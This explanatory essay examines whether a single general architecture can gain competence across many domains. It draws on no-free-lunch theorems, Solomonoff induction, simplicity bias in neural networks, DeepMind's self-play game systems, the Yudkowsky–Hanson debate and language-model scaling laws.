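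After tests on 4, 8 and 11, every survivor handles those three numbers correctly. But if the first population contained all possible functions equally often, only one survivor in 19 will pass a test on a new number, the same rate as chance. Selection helps with new tests only if the starting population already favoured some functions. Ebtekar and colleagues think simple chemistry would have ensured that it did.

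This adds a premise to the argument from the human brain. Evolution could produce a brain that can do physics without selecting for that ability, but only if physics has the same kinds of regularities that were useful for throwing stones and tracking animals.

### Solomonoff's universal predictor

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a starting assumption that was meant to suit every domain. He assumed that some computer program generates the data, and that shorter programs are more likely than longer ones. In its simplest form, his predictor reads a string of bits and forecasts the next one in three steps:

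1. Take every program for a fixed universal computer, and give a program of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves the weight.
2. Discard the programs whose output disagrees with the bits seen so far.
3. Make the probability of a 1 equal to the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that print a 1 next.

A fuller version covers sources that behave partly at random. For these, Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, gives the bound that Solomonoff proved. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program for the true source. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability and the true one, and square it. The expected total of these squares, over an endless run of predictions, is at most

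(ln 2 / 2) × K, or about 0.35 K.

The bound holds because the true source is one of the programs in the mixture, with a weight of about 2⁻ᴷ. The mixture therefore gives any string at least 2⁻ᴷ times the probability that the true source gives it. If we score both by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the mixture's total score is at most K bits below the true source's, or K ln 2 in natural logarithms. The squared difference at each step is at most half of the expected shortfall at that step, which gives the factor of one half.

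The bound is a worst-case guarantee for every source that a computer can simulate, and it requires no domain-specific tuning. It is consistent with Wolpert's theorem because the guarantee is not equally strong for all sources. The predictor may make a great many errors on a source whose shortest program is long.

Marcus Hutter later extended the idea from prediction to action in AIXI, a theoretical agent. AIXI uses the weighted programs to predict the results of each course of action, then chooses the one with the highest expected reward. Its definition has no separate parts for games, law or car design, so it is a clear example of a general architecture. But nobody can build it, because nobody can run its predictor.

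Some programs run forever without printing another bit, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so a computer can never finish adding up the weights. A cleverer method could not avoid this problem. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) explains why with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by repeatedly choosing a next bit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Solomonoff's predictor learns every sequence that a computer can generate, so no computer can run it, and any approximation that a computer can run loses this guarantee.

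Even if we ignore this difficulty, the bound may be too loose to be useful. Suppose the shortest program for how cars behave in crashes takes a million bits, or 125 kilobytes. The total squared error can then reach about 347,000. Each prediction that misses the true probability by at least 0.5 adds at least 0.25 to the total, so the bound permits nearly 1.4 million such misses. That guarantee is no use to a company with data from ten thousand crash tests. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) claims fast convergence in practice only for sequences that are not too complex.

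K also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most the length of a translator between the two languages. That length is negligible over an endless run but could easily matter more than all the data a real company has. Ebtekar and colleagues say that these supposed constants become large when the rival is a specialised method that uses background information.

Their remedy is to give the predictor access to everything its builders already have, such as a snapshot of the web, so that a short program can look up a fact or a piece of software instead of containing it. They prove that a rival can then do substantially better only if its code contains further information about the data. The resulting predictor has the completely general learning rule that Yudkowsky would like and the stock of human knowledge that Hanson thought a machine would need. It is still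 impossible to compute, so we can't infer from it how much work a practical version would take.

### Must a powerful predictor be complex?

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg proved that no predictor a computer can run is both simple and close to universal. He counted a sequence as learned if the predictor eventually stops making mistakes, and he allowed unlimited time, memory and data. He measured the complexity of both predictors and sequences by the length of the shortest program for each.

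The proof resembles Putnam's. For any predictor, we can write a slightly longer program that runs it and prints the opposite of each prediction. The predictor is wrong about every term of this output, so every predictor fails on some sequence that is about as simple as the predictor. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n.

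Legg's result sounds like Hanson's view that a powerful mind needs a great deal built into it. A predictor that can learn all sequences of complexity up to a million bits must itself contain roughly a million bits. It can't get these from observing the sequence, because Legg's result holds however long the predictor observes.

But Legg also describes a predictor that comes close to this minimum without resembling Hanson's million little pieces. It runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and copies one that agrees with the data. Almost all of its complexity is in a single number, the count of those programs that go on printing forever. A predictor can therefore be extremely complex in Legg's sense without having a separate part for any domain.

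The sequences that require such complexity are also practically impossible to compute. Legg proves that one short, fixed predictor can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to produce, at least from some point onward. This covers anything a computer could generate in a reasonable time. A simple predictor can also do well on some extremely complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 will eventually be right about any sequence that becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning.

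Hanson could rightly reply that the short predictor is useless in practice. After 100 bits, it has to run every program of up to 100 bits for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps in all. A learner that must answer within a second may need a lot of built-in knowledge to avoid such a search. We can't tell from Legg's theorem, which places no limit on computing time. The theorem rules out a simple, computable and fully universal learner, but it gives little support to the claim that each domain needs its own engineering. Legg expected work on very general predictors to become mainly experimental at some point, because the theory would be too hard to work with.

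### Simplicity in real data

Goldblum and colleagues argue that the no-free-lunch theorems are not directly relevant to building real models, because real data look nothing like data drawn uniformly at random from all possibilities. Their argument is based on compression. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so at most one string in about 500,000 can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. A large data set that compresses well therefore almost certainly was not drawn uniformly at random.

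A trained classifier can be used to compress labels. For example, 10,000 yes/no labels take 10,000 bits to store directly. If a classifier gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 every time, a standard coding method needs only about 0.152 bits per label, or 1,520 bits in all. If storing the classifier takes another 3,000 bits, the total is 4,520. The chance that labels drawn uniformly at random would compress this far is less than one in 2⁵⁴⁷⁹. Goldblum and colleagues did this calculation for a range of tabular data sets and two standard collections of small photographs, and compressed the labels of most of them far below their direct size.

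Compressible data would be little help if networks tended to learn complicated rules, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether they do. In one experiment, they took tables of data such as airline delays and advertising clicks, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small vision network on the images. The network was designed on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related, which is meaningless for columns in a table, but it still predicted well on new rows. The trained networks also compressed so well that a mathematical upper limit on their error, computed from their compressed size, was close to their error on the test data.

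Another experiment used number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15. GPT-3 gave exponentially lower probability to sequences that needed longer formulas, and this bias toward simple sequences was stronger in its larger versions. GPT-3 might have learned the bias from its training text, so the researchers ran a similar test on randomly initialised copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, which had not been trained on any text. These also produced simple repeating strings far more often than complicated ones.

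These experiments support the claim that one architecture can have a useful bias outside the domain it was built for, but they are weaker evidence about how widely that bias is useful. The untrained models produced strings of at most a hundred symbols, and a preference for repetition in such short strings is weak evidence of a bias that would help with something like contract law. The tables came from a public collection, and people tend to publish a table when they already expect some columns to predict another. A vision network can also do much better than chance at predicting airline delays while still doing worse than a method designed for tables.

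Goldblum and colleagues also consider a common form of domain-specific tuning, in which a person looks at the data and picks a suitable model. They calculate that an automatic procedure could choose among 100 million models using 20,000 held-back examples and that, with more than 99 per cent probability, the chosen model's error on new data would exceed its error on those examples by less than 3.4 percentage points. Choosing a model therefore needs little data, but the procedure would still have to train all 100 million, and somebody would have to make sure a good one was among them.

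When an earlier attempt to refute Wolpert's theorems appealed to short programs, he replied that such work assumes a distribution that favours short programs, which is consistent with the theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute the findings of Goldblum's team, but they ask what the complexity is low relative to, and why we should expect the next data set to resemble the earlier ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the related point that the choice of language used to measure simplicity is part of the inductive bias.

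The replies are correct about justification, since past successes cannot prove that the same bias will suit the next domain, but a forecaster doesn't need proof. If one bias has suited airline delays, photographs and number sequences, that is ordinary evidence that it will suit some other domains, just as a hundred sunrises are evidence for another. The objection about language is a bigger problem for a forecaster, because "real data are simple" predicts very little until someone specifies a measure by which data from a new domain could turn out not to be simple.

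### Why do large networks generalise?

A large network can memorise random labels perfectly, and some older theories predict that a model that flexible should do badly on new cases. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that theories several decades old explain why such models often do well. His main idea is the soft inductive bias, a preference for some solutions that doesn't rule out the others. He illustrates it with a fifteenth-order polynomial that has larger penalties on higher powers. The polynomial fits a line when the data lie on one, and uses the higher terms when the data curve in a complicated way. In his tests, it did at least as well as a quadratic and an unpenalised fifteenth-order polynomial at every size of data set.

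The same idea gives a bound for networks. Suppose a trained model has a shortest description of K bits and we measure its error rate on n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples from the same source is at most

training error + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

With 50,000 examples, 95 per cent confidence and a model that compresses to 10,000 bits, the second term is about 26 percentage points. At 1,000 bits, it falls to about 8 points. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a network with millions of them can have a strong guarantee if it compresses well. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits one such network to 16.6 per cent error on a standard set of photographs.

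This doesn't conflict with Wolpert's theorem. If the labels were drawn uniformly at random, a network could fit them only by memorising them. It would then compress so poorly that the bound, though still true, would be too loose to guarantee low error.

Wilson reports that larger networks often end up more compressible after training than smaller ones. One possible reason is that as a network gains parameters, simple solutions take up a larger share of the parameter settings that fit the data, so training is more likely to land on one. He mentions experiments in which researchers picked settings at random until one fitted the data, and found that it predicted new cases about as well as a normally trained network. If this is right, enlarging a network makes it more flexible and also strengthens its preference for simplicity. That would help explain how scaling could improve one design in many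 domains at once, though Wilson calls the cause of the stronger preference an open question.

Other researchers have looked for the source of the preference. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that compute yes/no functions like the three-bit one above. When they set the parameters at random, functions with short descriptions came up far more often than complicated ones. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) shows that another source is the common practice of keeping a network's weights small, which strongly favours short programs.

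Sterkenburg doubts that Solomonoff's theory adds much to such explanations. Mingard and colleagues measured simplicity with a popular compression algorithm, and he sees no good reason to treat that measure as a stand-in for a universal standard. He finds the result interesting but only a starting point, because researchers still have to work out which kinds of data suit this bias.

### What theory leaves to experiment

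Wilson's bound can certify a model only after someone has trained it, measured its error and compressed it, so a car company can't use it to predict whether a general network will find a compact rule for crashes. A network can also fail even when the domain is simple. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers, the design behind most language models, use a limited amount of computation on each input and fail at some simple recursive problems. A short program would solve these problems, but the network doesn't find it or can't run it.

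Whether one architecture can serve many domains therefore depends on two facts about the world that no theorem establishes. The first is whether the same bias suits cars, contracts and proteins well enough to learn each from the available data. The second is whether learning one makes another easier to learn. Two domains share structure if the shortest program that describes both is much shorter than the shortest programs for each added together. Nobody can compute those lengths, but researchers can train the same design in one domain after another and record how well it does and how much human help it needs each time.

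## What did self-play game systems show?

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran something close to that experiment with games. It built a program for Go, removed much of what was specific to Go, and trained nearly the same design on other games. The programs learned mainly by self-play, which means training on games against copies of themselves.

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, four games to one. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that experts had thought even grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away.

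### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017. It was stronger than AlphaGo and also simpler, so it is the easier one to explain first. Its single neural network takes a board position and produces two outputs. The first, p, is a probability for each possible move. The second, v, predicts the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network starts with random parameters, so both outputs are worthless at first. Training then repeats these steps:

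1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation follows one line of play until it reaches a position that the search has not yet examined, and applies the network there.
2. The program counts how often the search tried each move. These shares form a second set of probabilities, π, and the program picks its move from them.
3. When the game ends, the program records the result, z, as +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
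4. Training adjusts the network so that p moves towards π and v moves towards z.
5. The new network plays the old one, and replaces it if it wins at least 55 per cent of the games.

The search improves on the network's first guess because it looks ahead. At each point it tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n),

where Q is the average result predicted for the move so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is how often the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries for all moves together. The constant c is about 1.25 in the later programs described by Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*.

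Suppose the search has made 100 tries. Move A has a probability of 0.5 and has averaged 0.55 over 79 tries, while move B has a probability of 0.3 and has averaged 0.45 over 14. The formula gives A about 0.63 and B about 0.70, so the search tries B next, even though A has done better so far. B's bonus shrinks with each try, so if B keeps doing worse, the search goes back to A. If B turns out to be good, it can get most of the tries, and the network then learns to give it a higher probability.

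Training reduces the quantity

(z − v)² − Σ π log p + k‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over the moves and the last term keeps the network's parameters, θ, small. For example, suppose the network gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and predicted a result of 0.1. The search then spent 25, 70 and 5 per cent of its tries on them, and the player went on to win. The first term is 0.9², or 0.81, and the second is about 1.10. The second term would fall to its minimum of about 0.75 if the network's probabilities matched the search's.

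This loop uses no human games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, which would take a person more than 1,300 years at ten games a day. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. Silver and Hassabis (2017) report in *AlphaGo Zero* that it beat that version 100 games to 0 after three days. After 40 days, it had also passed Master, the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie.

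AlphaGo Zero played matches on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while the version that beat Lee Sedol used 48. Training took much more computing power. Plaat reports that updating the network alone used 64 graphics processors, and the program also had to generate millions of games.

### What DeepMind took out

The original AlphaGo had three networks. DeepMind trained the first on 160,000 human games until it predicted the human's move 57 per cent of the time, then improved it by self-play. The second predicted the winner. The third predicted the human's move only 24 per cent of the time but ran 1,500 times faster than the first, so the search could use it to play games quickly to the end.

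AlphaGo's networks also received 48 planes of input, each a 19 × 19 grid of numbers. Many of the planes encoded ideas Go players use, such as how many stones a move would capture, how many empty points a group of stones touches, and whether a chase across the board would succeed.

AlphaGo Zero dropped the human games, the quick playouts and almost all of those features. Its 17 planes contain only the positions of each side's stones over the last eight turns and whose turn it is. DeepMind kept the rules, the grid and the tree search, and tuned the search settings for Go. It also kept using the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position doesn't change its value, so the program made eight training examples from each position.

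Search, one of the parts that remained, added a lot of playing strength. Plaat puts the trained network without search about 2,000 Elo points below the full program. On the Elo rating scale, a player with a 200-point lead wins about 76 per cent of games, and a player with a 2,000-point lead loses about one game in 100,000.

The improvement over AlphaGo also had several causes. Merging the separate networks into one added about 600 points, and a newer network design added more than 600, so the 100–0 score doesn't measure how much the program gained by ignoring human games. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) quotes a more useful finding from DeepMind's paper, that pure self-play took only a few hours longer than training on human games and produced a much stronger program.

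### The same design in chess and shogi

Later in 2017, Silver, Hubert and colleagues introduced AlphaZero in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. It learned Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces can return to the board on the other side. They stopped using Go's board symmetries, which don't hold in chess and shogi because pawns move only forwards, and let the network predict draws. They also stopped testing each new network against the old one and used the same search settings for all three games.

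They still trained a separate network for each game, and some details changed:

| | Go | Chess | Shogi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input planes | 17 | 119 | 362 |
| Moves the output can represent | 362 | 4,672 | 11,259 |
| Exploration noise setting | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Training games | 21 million | 44 million | 24 million |
| Training time | 34 hours | 9 hours | 12 hours |
| Opponent in a 100-game match | AlphaGo Zero (3 days) | Stockfish | Elmo |
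| Won, drawn, lost | 60, 0, 40 | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 |

The first three rows show the domain-specific tuning. For instance, chess needs a plane for each kind of piece and others for castling rights and repeated positions. The noise makes the program try unusual moves in training, and its setting depends on the number of legal moves in a typical position. The engineers also set a maximum game length, and Plaat adds that Go had a slightly different schedule for the size of the training steps.

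AlphaZero needed much less chess-specific engineering than earlier programs. Stockfish, one of the strongest, used hand-made measures of king safety and pawn structure, an opening book, tables of solved endgames, and many rules for deciding which lines to skip. AlphaZero used none of these. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, though it examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million.

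Performance also did not depend much on how moves were encoded. When Silver and colleagues replaced the structured output for chess and shogi with a plain list of moves, training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost the same.

AlphaZero is a good test of generality because it succeeded at chess and shogi with a network design that DeepMind had developed for Go. The network is convolutional, so it applies the same pattern detectors everywhere on the board. That suits Go, where a local pattern means much the same thing wherever it appears. It suits chess and shogi less well. In chess, for example, pawns have special moves on certain ranks and a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

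In its 2017 match against AlphaZero, Stockfish had one gigabyte of working memory and a fixed one minute per move, so a critic could say these settings weakened it. In a later match, it had 32 gigabytes and three hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) reports that AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6. The other 839 were draws, so AlphaZero was clearly stronger but did not win most games.

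The Go match is harder to interpret. AlphaZero beat AlphaGo Zero without using the symmetries, but it trained on more than four times as many games, though with half as many simulations per move. The symmetries may well have been useful, with extra computation making up for their absence. DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's games and 64 newer ones to train the networks.

Other researchers have reduced the remaining work for each game. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes Galvanise Zero, an AlphaZero-style program that reads a game's rules in a standard notation. It plays chess, Amazons, international draughts and several other games without modification. Someone still has to write down each game's rules, but that takes far less work than building a specialized engine like Stockfish.

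### Learning without the rules

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognise the end of a game. In 2019 Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced all three with a learned model in a program called MuZero. Its network has three parts:

- One turns what the program observes, such as a board or a screen, into a list of numbers called a hidden state.
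- Another takes a hidden state and an imagined move, and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
- The last takes a hidden state and predicts good moves and the eventual result, as AlphaZero's network did.

During training, the program follows five moves of a real game and compares its predictions with what happened. The hidden state only has to lead to the right predictions, so it doesn't need to resemble a board.

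MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Its median Atari score was about 20 times a human tester's, on a scale where random play counts as zero. A version designed to need less data still reached about seven times the human score, using 200 million frames of each game, or about 39 days of continuous play.

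MuZero planned without being given the rules, but its environment still supplied the legal moves in the current position and the result of each move it actually played. The chess network also received the last 100 positions instead of eight so that it could predict draws correctly, which is a small piece of chess knowledge.

The differences between board games and Atari were larger. The Atari version took the last 32 screens and actions as input, used 50 simulations a move instead of 800, gave less weight to distant rewards, and measured some errors differently. However, these choices applied to Atari games as a group. Schrittwieser and colleagues had the search rescale values using the highest and lowest found so far, rather than giving it each game's maximum score.

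DreamerV3 went further by using one configuration for every task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023; published in *Nature* in 2025) tested it on more than 150 tasks, including robot control, Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and Minecraft. DreamerV3 also learns a model of its environment, but it learns from rewards in each task rather than from games against itself. It outperformed specialised methods that experts had tuned, mainly because techniques such as normalisation kept its learning stable when the size of the rewards and inputs varied.

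DreamerV3 learned without human examples to collect diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps. *TransDreamerV3* (2025) points out that DreamerV3 managed this only occasionally, and suggests that it may lack long-term memory.

This is the closest thing in the record to a direct measurement of domain-specific tuning, and the settings needed none. The result calls for some caution because most of the tasks came from well-known benchmarks, so the researchers could choose settings knowing roughly what the tasks would be like. AlphaZero's designers had less chance to do this because they carried settings over from Go.

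### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson

Yudkowsky discussed AlphaGo Zero soon after its release, before AlphaZero. He understood Hanson's view to be that the knowledge people have built up in each domain should prevent rapid gains in many domains at once. Yet AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of Go knowledge and became stronger. He also took Hanson's view to imply that adapting AI to a domain would take many components from many companies, but AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that.

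The results support him on the first point, though content still mattered. Plaat describes how AlphaGo Zero rediscovered joseki, the standard corner sequences that Go players study, from basic to advanced, and later tended to play its own variations instead. A strong player needs this kind of knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero showed that people don't have to supply it, at least in Go.

Self-play game systems also support Yudkowsky on simplicity. Outsiders rebuilt the system from DeepMind's papers without its code. Facebook and the Chinese company Tencent each made a version, and volunteers donated computing time to train another, called Leela Zero. Plaat describes a student project, limited to small games, whose code a reader can understand in an afternoon. The successful copies show that a simple design is hard to keep to oneself, which is some evidence against Yudkowsky's wider view that one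 project might get far ahead.

Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that do particular tasks better than any person, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting a line to data, and that AlphaGo Zero was one more. He had never claimed that researchers had found all such tools, but he doubted that this was the last one they would need, or close to it. In his experience, people solve most problems with complicated combinations of simple tools, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity. He therefore thought that one capable system built mainly from one tool was little evidence either way.

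This is a reasonable reply to AlphaGo Zero alone, but AlphaZero's success in chess is harder for Hanson to dismiss. Stockfish was the kind of complicated combination he had in mind. Programmers had refined it for years, and one general method overtook it after a few hours of training. So the success of a complicated combination doesn't show that the problem requires one.

In the discussion that followed, a reader who found Hanson's view more convincing said they would count long-run data showing AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex as evidence against it. The line from AlphaGo to MuZero is a short series of this kind. The systems covered more games while people supplied less for each game, although MuZero had to learn a model that AlphaZero didn't need. But the systems all came from one laboratory and only played games. Language models are a much closer test of Hanson's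 question, which was about breadth across an economy.

Yudkowsky expected the objection that Go is a closed system. He suggested that Hanson's supporters might now argue that the real world is full of facts that even a very fast AI would find hard to learn. He asked them to state this assumption openly so that others could look for evidence against it.

The assumption seems at least partly right. A Go program can generate a huge number of games and determine with certainty who won each one. A car company can't crash five million cars, and a law firm can't hold five million trials. MuZero and DreamerV3 don't need to be given the rules, but they still learn from huge amounts of easily generated experience. We can therefore learn little from the game results about domains where experience is hard to collect, except that not having the rules need not be an obstacle.

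### Was AlphaZero a blank slate?

DeepMind described its programs as learning *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus, a psychologist, thought this was badly overstated. He treated what a system can do as a product of its experience and three built-in things: algorithms, ways of representing the world, and knowledge. A real blank slate would have almost nothing except experience.

AlphaGo Zero had a good deal of all four. Its programmers built in tree search, convolution, the board and the rules. They used the symmetries for Go and left them out for chess, which required knowing both games. Most of the paper's seventeen authors knew Go well, and one, Fan Hui, had been European champion.

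Marcus is right about this, and it matters a lot, since AlphaGo Zero gained 2,000 Elo points from its search. But a built-in part can be useful in many domains. DeepMind used tree search in Go, chess, shogi and Atari, so it belongs to the architecture, unlike the rules of chess, which are useful only in chess. Wolpert's theorem already implied that a learner needs built-in assumptions, so the question is whether each new domain needs new ones.

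Marcus thought that a general system would probably need different built-in machinery for different domains. He expected board games to need tree search, language to need ways of manipulating grammatical trees, and social problems to need a built-in understanding of other minds. He also predicted that a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than the separate systems had, because DeepMind's earlier Atari system had no tree search and he thought search was of little value in Atari games. Researchers were able to check this prediction soon afterwards.

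MuZero was that system, and it proved him partly right. It had more built-in algorithms than AlphaZero, because it had to learn a model as well as search, but less built-in knowledge, because its search did not use the game's rules.

Search also helped in at least one Atari game. When Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a similar network on Ms. Pac-Man with a standard method that didn't use search, it learned more slowly and ended with a much lower score. Once a network was trained, though, extra search during play helped much less in Atari than in Go, so Marcus was closer to right about playing Atari games than about learning to play them.

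Marcus's remaining doubts, about flexibility, have held up better. A person who knows Go can play on a smaller board, try to lose, or say whether a position is symmetrical. Marcus doubted that DeepMind's programs could do any of this without retraining, and he saw no evidence that they could transfer what they learned in one game to another. Plaat confirms that a network trained for chess can't play Go well.

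AlphaZero's architecture was general, but each trained network played only one game. DeepMind trained a new network from random parameters for each game, so having learned chess gave the program no advantage in shogi. This doesn't count against Yudkowsky's passage about toasters and dishwashers, in which he made an exception for chess programs.

### Where engineers put domain knowledge back

David Wu started KataGo, an open-source Go program, by modifying the AlphaGo Zero method. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), he compared it with Leela Zero and Facebook's ELF OpenGo, using ratings based on about 21,000 games. KataGo reached comparable strength with roughly a fiftieth of the computation.

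Much of this gain came from changes that could help in other games too, and the rest came from knowledge of Go. Wu restored some hand-made inputs, such as whether a chase would succeed, and trained the network to predict both the winner and who would own each point at the end of the game.

KataGo shows that domain knowledge can replace some computation, which matters a great deal to anyone with thirty processors instead of five thousand. It doesn't show that Go requires special engineering, since AlphaZero had already managed without it. A forecast about what a general design can eventually achieve might therefore be right even while most people in the field still use a tuned one because it needs less computation.

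Self-play systems needed another kind of help in two video games. In one of them, StarCraft II, players command armies in real time and see only part of the map. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the highest human league in 2019, but it began by imitating many human games, and its later training continued to encourage human strategies. Random play hardly ever produces a sensible StarCraft strategy, so self-play alone had little to learn from.

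OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in the same year. It learned by self-play from random parameters and didn't use human games, though it is sometimes wrongly grouped with AlphaStar as a system that needed human data. Its engineers did, however, shape the rewards by hand, giving it credit for things like collecting gold and destroying towers, because a match involves thousands of decisions and it is hard to tell from a win at the end which ones were good.

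Both kinds of help count as domain-specific tuning. In Go, systems could learn from the rules and the final result alone. For longer games with more hidden information, engineers again had to supply knowledge of good play. Marcus had warned that Go was an unusually favourable case because both players can see the whole board.

### Defeats by weak opponents

All the scores so far measure how well a program does against opponents trying to play well. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) instead tested KataGo against a program trained solely to beat a frozen copy of it. This adversary eventually won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is normally superhuman.

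Human amateurs could easily beat the adversary at Go. It beat KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring, and KataGo did not respond to the threat until it was too late. The same trick worked on other strong Go programs that the adversary had not trained against. A strong human player also learned it and beat KataGo repeatedly without a computer's help. When the developers trained KataGo against the attack, the weakness shrank but did not disappear.

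One estimate in the paper puts the victim, KataGo, slightly above Lee Sedol. The researchers treat this estimate cautiously because it relies on a chain of ratings through several versions of AlphaGo and on a guess about how Lee would play with one second to think. A single rating also can't describe the results, because KataGo beats the amateur, the amateur beats the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo.

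A few lines of code can check whether any group of stones is surrounded, whatever its shape. KataGo's network seems to have learned a substitute for this check that works for the shapes common in self-play, where rings of stones are rare. Both players in self-play have the same weaknesses, so neither is likely to exploit them, and millions more games can leave a weakness uncorrected.

These defeats illustrate the difference between a typical-case forecast and a worst-case guarantee. Someone who predicted in 2015 that Go programs would soon beat the best professionals was right, but a guarantee that such a program would beat every amateur would have been wrong, even in a single board game with complete rules.

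## Did language models gain wide competence from one simple architecture?

One trained language model can translate, write programs and answer questions about contracts, whereas each of AlphaZero's networks played a single game. The language model also learns mostly from text people have already written, rather than from games against itself.

### Learning to predict text

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Almost all leading models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It makes a prediction in four steps:

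1. The network converts each token into a list of numbers.
2. A layer updates each list with information from the lists for earlier tokens. Training determines which earlier tokens matter, so that "it", for example, can draw on the noun it refers to.
3. Dozens more layers of the same design, each with its own parameters, repeat the process.
4. The network converts the last list into probabilities for the next token.

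Training compares these probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty, or loss, is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to that token. If the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6 after "The capital of France is", the loss is 0.51. At 0.9, it would be 0.11. Training changes the parameters slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

Predicting text well requires many skills, so nobody has to define separate tasks. A network that accurately predicts the second half of a bilingual document has to translate, and one that accurately predicts the end of a worked sum has to add. People have written about nearly everything they do, so this one objective covers a huge number of domains. An engineer can describe the architecture in a few pages, but the learned content fills billions of parameters. Hanson was right that a capable system would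 need a great deal of content, but most of it came from text people had written for each other.

GPT-3, an early example, had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers, and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens. To set it a task, a user wrote a few solved examples followed by an unsolved one, and GPT-3 continued the pattern without any change to its parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) compared it with specialised systems on SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding. With 32 examples per test, GPT-3 scored 71.8. BERT-Large, an older network trained further on data for each test, scored 69.0, but the best specialised system scored 89.0. GPT-3 was remarkably broad, but anyone who wanted the best result on one of these tests still had good reason to build a specialised system.

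### What a scaling law predicts

Researchers can estimate a language model's loss before they train it. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

L = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

- L is the average loss per token on new text.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly.
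- A and a determine how much loss a limited number of parameters adds, and how quickly this falls as N grows.
- B and b do the same for a limited amount of data.

Their fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, a = 0.34, B = 410.7 and b = 0.28. Doubling the parameters cuts the second term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the data cuts the third by about 18 per cent. A model with GPT-3's size and amount of training data should have a loss of 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251, or about 2.00. Hoffmann and colleagues' model, Chinchilla, had only 70 billion parameters but 1.4 trillion training tokens, which gives 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the data in 2024 and got noticeably different constants, so the exact figures are less reliable than the general shape.

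The formula describes the kind of progress Hanson emphasised, in which researchers run old methods with more computing power. Yudkowsky had expected far less hardware to be enough. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cites his rough estimate that a mind about as smart as a person's could probably run on a 2008 desktop computer. The paper argues that growth in computing power may have been the central trend in AI since 2012, but it also points out that a better transformer would help with speech and images as well as text, which fits Yudkowsky's view that a good architecture is useful in many domains.

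We can't predict how well a model will do in any one domain from a smooth fall in L, because L is an average over all tokens. If one token in 1,000 comes from contract law, the loss on those tokens could rise by a whole unit while adding only 0.001 to the average. L also weights every token equally, regardless of importance. A missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a contract, but it counts as one token, just as a badly chosen adjective does.

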